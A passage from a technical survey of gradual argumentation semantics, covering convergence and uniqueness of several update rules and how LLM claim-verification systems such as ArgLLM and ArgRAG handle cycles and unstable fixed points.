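The maximum is 0 when an argument has no attackers. Dividing by $1+r_j$ reduces the effect of an attacker that is itself strongly attacked, which is a graded form of Dung's idea of defence. If two claims with base scores of 0.9 attack each other, each has an acceptability of 0.621 and a rejectability of 0.383. The h-categoriser gives each claim 0.572.

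Two variants also count the attackers. The effect can be seen when all base scores are 1, argument A has one unattacked attacker, and argument B has two attackers, each weakened by being attacked. The simplest version gives B a strength of 0.75 and A a strength of 0.5. The variant that gives priority to the number of attackers ranks A higher, at 0.333 to B's 0.313.

Wang and Shen prove that updating converges on every attack graph, but not that the fixed point is unique. A version of the scaling argument for the h-categoriser shows that it is. Suppose there were two fixed points, $p$ and $q$, and let $c<1$ be the largest factor for which $p\ge cq$ and $q\ge cp$. Then some argument's acceptability in one of them, say $p$, is exactly $c$ times its acceptability in $q$, so the divisor in its formula must be $1/c$ times as large in $p$ as in $q$. The constant 1 in the divisor prevents this, because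 weaker attacks on the attackers can compensate for at most a third of the shortfall it creates.

### Adding supports

In 2026 Wang and Shen extended the idea to graphs with supports and separated the two numbers more sharply. Supporters now affect only acceptability, and attackers affect only rejectability. Each argument acts on others with a force $h_j$ that combines its two numbers. In the quality-based semantics, $S_i$ is the largest force among an argument's supporters and $T_i$ the largest among its attackers:

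$$a_i=\beta_i+(1-\beta_i)\frac{S_i}{1+S_i},\qquad r_i=\frac{T_i}{1+T_i},\qquad h_j=\frac{a_j}{1+r_j}.$$

Updating starts with every acceptability at its base score and every rejectability at 0.

The cardinality-based semantics replaces $S_i$ with the number of supporters plus their average force, and $T_i$ with the same sum for attackers. The hybrid semantics uses total force instead of average force. Both ignore arguments whose acceptability is 0.

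For all three versions, Wang and Shen state that updating converges on every graph and that the limit is the only solution of the equations. The paper gives no proofs, but the slope method supplies them. Substituting the first two equations into the third leaves one equation per argument:

$$h_i=\frac{\beta_i+S_i}{1+S_i}\cdot\frac{1+T_i}{1+2T_i}.$$

The slopes of the right-hand side with respect to $S_i$ and $T_i$ add up to at most 1, and their sum equals 1 only when $T_i=0$. Since $S_i$ and $T_i$ are maxima, an update brings any two different lists of forces closer together, regardless of in-degree. The updates therefore converge to a unique fixed point.

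The other two versions contract faster. An argument with $m$ supporters has $S_i\ge m$, which limits its supporters' combined effect to $m/(1+m)^2$, at most 1/4. The limit for attackers is 1/9. Each update therefore multiplies the error by at most $1/4+1/9=13/36$, and ten updates bring it below 0.0001 on any graph with positive base scores. Because the count is in the divisor, each attacker or supporter matters less as others are added, which doesn't happen with a plain sum.

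The cardinality-based and hybrid equations can have more than one solution when base scores are 0. If two arguments with base score 0 support each other, the equations hold when both acceptabilities are 0 and also when both are 0.618. Acceptabilities updated from the base scores stay at 0, so the semantics still gives one answer, but the uniqueness theorems for these two versions are false as stated.

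On Potyka's random benchmark, updating took at most 13 steps to bring every change below 0.0001. As expected from the slope bounds, the number of steps did not grow with the size of the graph. A graph of 3,000 arguments took about 0.1 seconds on a laptop. The quality-based version usually needed the most steps.

The smallest two-group graph, on which DF-QuAD swings between 0 and 1, is a harder test than the random graphs. Under the quality-based semantics, with base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the stronger argument settles at an acceptability of 0.927 and a rejectability of 0.399, and the weaker one settles at 0.459 and 0.266.

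### What two numbers leave undecided

Suppose two claims with base scores of 0.9 attack each other and have no supporters. Each keeps an acceptability of 0.9, because only supporters can change it. The rejectability $r$ satisfies

$$r=\frac{0.9}{1.9+r},$$

which gives 0.393. The cardinality-based and hybrid versions give 0.609.

In all three versions, an argument's acceptability never falls below its base score, however many attackers it has. When the jobs debate includes U's attack on L, the quality-based semantics gives U an acceptability of 0.583, above its base score of 0.5, and a rejectability of 0.410. L has an acceptability of 0.9 and a rejectability of 0.293. DF-QuAD, which weighs attack against support, gives U a strength of 0.345.

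Acceptability and rejectability show which of two arguments is stronger, counting both attackers and supporters, only when one argument has both the higher acceptability and the lower rejectability. Wang and Shen leave combining the two numbers into one overall strength to future work, and the choice of method can reverse a ranking. For example, a claim with base score 0.9 and one unattacked attacker of base score 1 has an acceptability of 0.9 and a rejectability of 0.5. Subtracting rejectability from acceptability gives 0.4, which ranks the claim below an unattacked claim of base score 0.5. Using the force $h$ gives 0.6, which ranks it above.

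The force is the natural candidate because it is already the single number that each argument passes on. But it shows the familiar limit on attacks, which can remove at most a third of an argument's force under the quality-based semantics and at most half under the other two. Applying a much steeper formula after updating has settled would not endanger convergence, but defeat would still propagate just as weakly through the graph. For example, let D attack a claim C, both with base scores of 1, and let there be no other edges. C's rejectability is 0.5. If an unattacked argument with base score 1 now attacks D, Dung's theory rejects D and accepts C, but the quality-based semantics only lowers C's rejectability to 0.4.

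Wang and Shen point out that in the cardinality-based and hybrid versions, enough supporters bring acceptability close to 1 and enough attackers bring rejectability close to 1, which they regard as a form of open-mindedness. But both versions respond too strongly to the mere presence of an argument. A supporter with an acceptability of 0.001 lifts a base score of 0.1 to 0.55, while a supporter with an acceptability of exactly 0 has no effect. The Euler-based semantics was meant to prevent such jumps.

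### Fuzzy labelling

In *Changing One's Mind* (2011), da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata proposed a scheme for an agent that trusts the sources of its arguments to different degrees. An argument's base score is the agent's trust in the most reliable source of that argument. In their example, a judge in a murder trial fully trusts two witnesses but gives the coroner, who is often drunk, a trust of only 0.3.

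Their rule allows an argument at most its base score, and at most 1 minus the strength of its strongest attacker. Updating starts from the base scores and moves each strength halfway to this limit:

$$s_i^{(k+1)}=\tfrac12 s_i^{(k)}+\tfrac12\min\Big\{\beta_i,\;1-\max_{j\in\mathrm{Att}(i)}s_j^{(k)}\Big\}.$$

This is Euler's method applied to continuous updating, with a step size of 0.5. The strengths of two mutual attackers with base scores of 1 go straight to 0.5 instead of alternating, as they would with full steps.

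Da Costa Pereira and colleagues state that the procedure converges on every attack graph, but their proof for cycles has a gap. It relies on the claim that if the strengths on a cycle of $n$ arguments add up to less than $n/2$, the next update raises the total. Their own example, a cycle of three arguments with base scores of 1, 0.4 and 0.2, contradicts this. After one update the total is 1.3, below 1.5, but the next update lowers it to 1.2. The strengths still converge, to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2.

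The theorem is nevertheless true. A full step never increases the largest difference between two lists of strengths, since neither the maximum nor the minimum in the formula can magnify a change. Shiro Ishikawa proved in 1976 that repeatedly averaging the output of such a map with the current values always leads to a fixed point if the set of possible values is convex, closed and bounded.

The same property makes the result stable. If no base score changes by more than 0.01, no final strength does either. With two camps of two arguments each, such a change can decide the winner under DF-QuAD, but under this semantics base scores of 0.90 and 0.89 lead to final strengths of 0.505 and 0.495.

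Fuzzy labelling also responds strongly to attack, since one attacker of strength 1 reduces its target to 0, but it does not guarantee a unique solution. Two mutual attackers with base scores of 1 have the same line of fixed points as under DF-QuAD. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues accept this and treat the values between 0 and 1 as degrees of being undecided. The starting values determine which solution is reached. Each half step preserves the difference between the two strengths, so base scores of 0.9 and 0.8 lead to 0.55 and 0.45. If the base scores add up to 1 or less, the attacks have no effect.

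When all base scores are 1, the fixed points correspond to Dung's complete extensions. Updating from the base scores leads to the most cautious of these, the grounded extension. The first update sets every attacked argument to 0.5. After that, arguments in the grounded extension rise to 1, the arguments they attack fall to 0, and the rest stay at 0.5.

### The Gabbay-Rodrigues iteration

Gabbay and Rodrigues wanted a procedure that takes any starting values and finds a nearby complete extension. Their values $v_i$ begin as a guess about which arguments to accept, which could come from a vote or from merging several people's views. If $M_i$ is the current value of argument $i$'s strongest attacker, the new value is

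$$v_i'=(1-v_i)\min\{\tfrac12,\,1-M_i\}+v_i\max\{\tfrac12,\,1-M_i\}.$$

This too is an average, but the weights depend on the argument's current value. The formula is easier to follow when measured from one half:

$$v_i'-\tfrac12=\begin{cases}-(M_i-\tfrac12)(1-v_i) & M_i\ge\tfrac12\\[4pt] -(M_i-\tfrac12)\,v_i & M_i<\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The new value lies on the opposite side of 0.5 from the strongest attacker's value, and is usually closer to 0.5. Suppose every argument has an attacker and all values lie strictly between 0 and 1, and let $e$ be the largest distance of any value from 0.5. After an update, the largest distance is at most $e(\tfrac12+e)$, which is smaller than $e$, so all the values converge to 0.5.

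An argument at exactly 1 stays there after an update only if all its attackers are at 0, and an argument at exactly 0 stays there only if some attacker is at 1. Gabbay and Rodrigues prove that, in a graph of $n$ arguments, all the unjustified 0s and 1s disappear within $n$ updates. The arguments still at 1 then form a set that defends itself. Every value converges to 0, ½ or 1, and these limits describe the smallest complete extension containing that set.

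Two mutual attackers show how differently the schemes use their starting values:

| Starting values | Fuzzy labelling | Gabbay-Rodrigues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.99 and 0 | 0.99, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The 2011 formula for fuzzy labelling leaves the values 1 and 0 unchanged, although Gabbay and Rodrigues say it would turn them into ½ and 0. They also object, correctly, that an unattacked argument that starts at 0 stays at 0 under fuzzy labelling, whereas Dung's theory accepts it. This is a fault if the starting value is a guess about acceptance, which the procedure should correct, but not if it measures trust in a source, since a lack of attackers is no reason to raise that trust.

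A correct initial guess for one argument can be lost because the guess for another is wrong. Suppose W and Z attack each other, Y also attacks W, and an unattacked argument X attacks Y. The set {X, W} is a complete extension. But if Y starts at any value above 0, W drops below 1 before X has defeated Y, and both W and Z end up at 0.5. Gabbay and Rodrigues suggest running the procedure again with X and Y fixed at their limits and W and Z reset to their initial values, which keeps W at 1.

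The iteration works well for computing Dung's extensions. Rodrigues's *GRIS* describes a program that starts every argument at 0.5 and obtains the grounded extension from the arguments that converge to 1. The iteration is of little use for graded strengths, because any grading in the starting values disappears in the limit. Gabbay and Rodrigues's *Degrees of “in”, “out” and “undecided” in Argumentation Networks* later took up this limitation, that three-valued verdicts cannot show how firmly an argument is accepted or rejected.

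## Mutually attacking claims in AI debate graphs

Most systems that score a language model's arguments with a gradual semantics never produce cycles, because they are designed to build only trees. The model writes and rates the arguments, and each argument attacks or supports exactly one other. Rival answers either have separate trees or don't appear side by side.

### Trees by design

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArgLLM, a system whose design later work followed. It prompts a language model for one argument for a claim and one against. In the larger version, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The model then rates how likely each argument is to be valid, as a percentage, and these ratings become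 the base scores. The claim's own base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's rating. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5. When the model rated the claim, accuracy was about the same as when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

Besides avoiding oscillation, the tree shape gives each argument only one path to the claim. The argument counts for the claim if that path contains an even number of attacks, and against it if the number is odd. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument that counts for the claim never lowers the claim's strength. A user who disputes a rating therefore knows which way a correction will push the result. This can fail when an argument has several paths to the claim, even if the graph has no cycles. *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and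 Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik, 2026) gives an acyclic graph where strengthening one argument first raises another argument's strength and then lowers it.

For questions with several possible answers, Freedman and colleagues suggest applying the method to each answer separately. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) does this for decisions. Each option is the root of its own tree, with any number of attackers and supporters, and DF-QuAD scores each tree.

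Systems with several models use the same graph structure. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) merges trees that two or three agents build for the same forecast. It merges two arguments if they have similar meanings and both attack, or both support, the same argument. The merged argument gets the average or the maximum of the two base scores, and averaging usually gave better forecasts. *MArgE* (2025) also combines several models' evidence about a single claim. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses only one layer of arguments below the claim, but trains the model to write them, with rewards that depend on the semantics. In *Latent Debate* (2025), the arguments come from the layers of a model's network, and all edges between layers run from lower to higher.

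*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes the system closest to a real debate. One language model plays several speakers, who each make an argument for or against a candidate answer. In a second round, each speaker can support or attack the first-round arguments, including their own. The debate ends there, so no speaker can answer a reply and create a cycle. The graph shows a contradiction between two first-round arguments only if a speaker makes a new argument pointing it out.

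*Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet, 2022) describes an older experiment, without language models, in which agents argue in one shared graph. When an agent adds an argument, it also adds all the attacks between that argument and those already there. An agent that is unhappy with the main claim's current strength looks for an argument that would bring it closer to the agent's own opinion. To choose, the agent has to know what strength each possible move would produce, so the main claim needs a single strength in every possible graph. The experiment used the weighted h-categoriser, which would give a single strength even if the attacks formed cycles.

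### An exception with cycles

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) allows cycles. Its system checks a claim against five or ten passages from a document search. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. The model then picks out pairs of passages that support or contradict each other, and the system links each pair with edges in both directions. All base scores are 0.5. The system computes strengths using quadratic energy in continuous time and calls the claim true if its strength is at least 0.5. On a set of public-health claims, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 83.8% without a search to 89.8% with ArgRAG and ten passages.

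Gorur and colleagues chose ArgLLM over ArgRAG because their merging method needs trees and ArgRAG might produce cycles. ArgRAG's cycles can't cause endless oscillation under continuous updating, though. Every edge between passages is mutual and quadratic energy uses the plain sum, so the energy function for mutual graphs guarantees that the passages' strengths settle. The claim only receives edges, so its strength settles too.

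The remaining risk is that the passages have more than one fixed point. Suppose the search returns three passages that support the claim and three that contradict it, and the model marks passages on the same side as supporting each other and passages on opposite sides as contradicting each other. Each passage then has two supporters and three attackers among the other passages. From equal base scores, all six settle at 0.424. Their effects on the claim cancel, so it stays at exactly 0.5 and the system labels it true. ArgLLM would have labeled it false because it requires a score above 0.5.

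That balance is unstable because a full update multiplies a small lead for one side by about 1.5. If the three supporting passages have base scores of 0.51 instead of 0.50, they rise to 0.84, the contradicting ones fall to 0.08, and the claim ends at 0.92. If the contradicting passages get the extra 0.01 instead, the claim ends at 0.08. When both sides have the same number of passages, this happens only with at least three per side, since two per side give only one fixed point.

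Zhu and colleagues invite users to contest a result by changing base scores. In their example, a user lowers one passage to 0.1 and raises an opposing one to 0.9, and the claim's strength drops to 0.46. This large change in the evidence has an understandable effect, but in the balanced six-passage graph, a correction too small to be meaningful would decide the verdict.

### Two meanings of oscillation

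Ganguly and colleagues study how verdicts change as people add arguments to a debate. They use only acyclic graphs, which they note is a common restriction, because updating may not converge on cyclic ones, which would leave some strengths undefined.

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2024) looks for the smallest set of changes that explains why two arguments have swapped ranks. Its examples are also acyclic, mainly for simplicity, and its software needs a semantics that gives every argument a strength. The definitions, however, are more general and include a symbol for an undefined strength. If two arguments have strengths before an update and one has none afterwards, that counts as a change to explain. The definitions would therefore cover a new attack that closes a loop and makes the strengths oscillate.

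Ganguly and colleagues use "oscillation" differently, to mean that an argument's strength crosses a threshold from one version of the debate to the next. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, an attacking argument of strength 0.6 lowers the claim's strength to 0.32. If an argument of strength 0.9 then attacks the attacker, the claim recovers to 0.752. The claim has crossed the threshold twice, although each of the three graphs is acyclic and its strengths can be computed in one pass.

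Argument strengths can oscillate between evaluations as the debate changes the arguments or base scores, or within a single evaluation while these stay fixed. Waiting for the debate to finish avoids only the first kind of oscillation, and smaller update steps can stop only some cases of the second.

### One debate, three graphs

Suppose two AI debaters disagree about what caused a website to fail.

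- X: a database failure caused it. Base score 0.5.
- Y: a network fault caused it. Base score 0.5.
- P: the database logged errors a minute before the failure. Base score 0.8. P supports X.
- Q: a router restarted that morning. Base score 0.6. Q supports Y.

In the simplest graph, evidence P supports claim X and evidence Q supports claim Y, which gives two separate trees. A second graph adds one-way attacks from the evidence, so that P also attacks Y and Q also attacks X. Kampik and colleagues use this pattern in their main example, where one argument supports buying a commodity and attacks selling it. The third graph keeps the two supports and makes X and Y attack each other.

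| Graph | DF-QuAD: X | DF-QuAD: Y | Quadratic energy: X | Quadratic energy: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trees | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.695 | 0.632 |
| One-way attacks from the evidence | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.519 | 0.481 |
| Mutual attack | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0.541 | 0.502 |

X scores higher than Y in every row, so all three graphs pick the same answer. They differ on whether Y is acceptable, taking 0.5 as the threshold. With separate trees, both answers pass comfortably, although they contradict each other. With one-way attacks, only X passes. With mutual attacks, whether Y passes depends on the semantics. It fails under DF-QuAD but passes narrowly under quadratic energy and under the MLP-based rule, which gives X 0.573 and Y 0.507. Mutual attacks therefore don't guarantee that at most one of two rival answers passes.

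The graphs also differ in how bad news for one answer affects the other. Suppose a technician shows that the database's clock was wrong, which adds an attacker of strength 0.9 against P and reduces P from 0.8 to 0.08. Under DF-QuAD, the results become:

| Graph | X | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trees | 0.540 | 0.800 | none |
| One-way attacks from the evidence | 0.240 | 0.760 | +0.360 |
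| Mutual attack | 0.187 | 0.707 | +0.240 |

Separate trees treat the answers as unrelated. This is reasonable if both could be false, for instance because a power cut is also possible, or if only the ranking matters. It works poorly if one of the two must be true, because discrediting one should then strengthen the other.

Using one-way attacks means assuming that whatever supports one answer counts equally against the other. That may be true of the log entry, but it might not be true of a report that the database was due for an upgrade, which makes a database failure slightly more likely without giving much reason to doubt a network fault. In this graph, X's base score also has no effect on Y's result, which would be the same even if X had started at 0.99.

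When X and Y attack each other, everything that makes X strong, including its base score, counts against Y, and vice versa. This comes closest to what "these answers contradict each other" means, but it creates a cycle. The cycle is harmless here because, under DF-QuAD, its gain is 0.25 and every starting point leads to the same strengths.

The order of calculation also affects the result. In the third graph, support and attack partly cancel before they reach the base score. One could instead score the trees first and then let X and Y attack each other, using each claim's tree strength under the same semantics as its new base score. DF-QuAD then gives 0.643 and 0.286, and quadratic energy gives 0.565 and 0.479, so both semantics now reject Y. For a pair of claims under DF-QuAD, this method amounts to treating the tree strengths as independent probabilities and then ruling out that both answers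 are true. It seems better when the evidence for each answer is separate.

A one-way attack between the answers themselves is the worst option. If the second debater presents Y as a reply to X, a system that draws an edge from each reply to its target will record an attack from Y on X but not from X on Y. DF-QuAD then gives Y 0.8 and X only 0.5, so Y wins despite its weaker evidence. If X had been the reply, X would have won by 0.9 to 0.35. The contradiction is the same in both cases, but the answer given second wins.

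### A checking procedure

For a graph with cycles, it makes sense to start with checks that take little computation and can be conclusive, and to run simulations only for what they leave unresolved. The outage debate with mutual attack and the six-passage graph illustrate these checks.

The first step is to split the graph into groups of arguments that can all reach one another, which standard algorithms do in time proportional to the number of arguments and edges. The second is to solve the groups in order, since later arguments cannot affect earlier ones. Ganguly and colleagues use the same fact to show that a debate's existing verdicts cannot change if new arguments never attack or support old ones. In the outage debate, P and Q come first and X and Y form a group of two. In the other graph, the six passages form one group and the claim comes last. The split shows where cycles can matter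 and gives exact strengths upstream of them, but it does not determine what happens inside a group.

The next step is to compare the in-degree inside each group, ignoring edges from earlier groups, with the limit that guarantees convergence. If base scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, the limit is 4 for the MLP-based and Euler-based rules and 1 for quadratic energy and DF-QuAD. A group that passes has exactly one answer, and updating always reaches it. X and Y pass because each has one edge from inside the group. The six passages fail because each has five, but this doesn't show whether they have more than one answer or whether updating converges.

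If a group contains only attacks, one can compute upper and lower bounds that close in on the fixed points. When earlier arguments support the group, the upper bound should start at 1 instead of the base scores, because support can raise strengths above them. If the bounds meet, there is only one fixed point. If a gap remains, the number of fixed points is unknown, but any argument whose lower bound is above 0.5 still passes the threshold in the long run.

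The same calculation works with supports, although the bounds meet less often. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 for every argument. It computes each new lower bound from the supporters' lower bounds and the attackers' upper bounds, and each new upper bound from the supporters' upper bounds and the attackers' lower bounds. On the six passages, the bounds stop at 0.076 and 0.839, which puts the claim between 0.08 and 0.92. Both extremes can occur in this graph, but in general the bounds may be wider than the range of strengths that can occur.

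Running continuous updating from several starting points can reveal multiple fixed points in groups that are still undecided. Useful starts include the base scores and, for each side, a start with that side's arguments at 1 and its opponents at 0. For the six passages, the two one-sided starts give the claim strengths of 0.92 and 0.08. Two runs that settle on different strengths prove that there is more than one fixed point, while agreement between runs is weaker evidence that there is only one. If a second fixed point attracts 5% of all starting points, 20 random starts have a 36% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 starts to bring that chance below 5%.

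Each run also needs a check that it has settled at a stable fixed point. Applying the update map once more should leave the strengths almost unchanged, and the eigenvalues of the map's Jacobian at those strengths should all have real parts below 1. From equal base scores, the six passages stop at 0.424 and pass the first test, but they fail the second because of the eigenvalue of 1.5, so the fixed point is unstable. If the strengths keep changing, a longer run with smaller steps may reveal a cycle, though no finite run can rule out slow convergence.

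Running only from the base scores gives a single answer, but that answer may depend on tiny differences in those scores. Shifting the scores by 0.01, which is one percentage point on the scale Freedman and colleagues ask their models to use, tests for this. The test shifts each base score up and down separately, then shifts all of them together in favour of one answer and against the other.

The six passages fail this test completely, but the outage debate passes it under DF-QuAD. Shifting every base score by 0.01 against X and in favour of Y lowers X from 0.667 to 0.641 and raises Y from 0.467 to 0.494, so a threshold of 0.5 still accepts only X. Under quadratic energy, the ranking is reliable at this level of precision, but the decision to accept Y is not. X stays ahead of Y under the same shift, at 0.526 to 0.513, but lowering only Y's base score by 0.01 takes Y from 0.502 to 0.492, below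 the threshold.

Passing the test shows only that errors of about 0.01 don't matter, and a model's ratings can be off by much more. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a user notices a fallacy in an attacking argument and cuts its base score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the verdict from false to true. For larger errors, testing only the two ends of a plausible range isn't enough, because an argument's effect can change direction between them, as it does in the acyclic graph of Ganguly and colleagues.

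If all runs give the claim nearly the same strength, the report should state that strength. If the strengths differ but all fall on the same side of the threshold, it should state their range and the shared verdict. If they fall on both sides, there is no verdict, and listing the outcomes is more informative. For the six passages, the report would list two strengths for the claim, 0.92 if the supporting passages prevail and 0.08 if the contradicting ones do.

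Some systems can already report an inconclusive result. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* labels claims true, false or uncertain according to their strength. But a strength near 0.5 can come from a lack of evidence, which calls for more searching, or from two strong sides in balance, which calls for a closer look at the conflicting passages. A separate label for several fixed points would distinguish the two cases.
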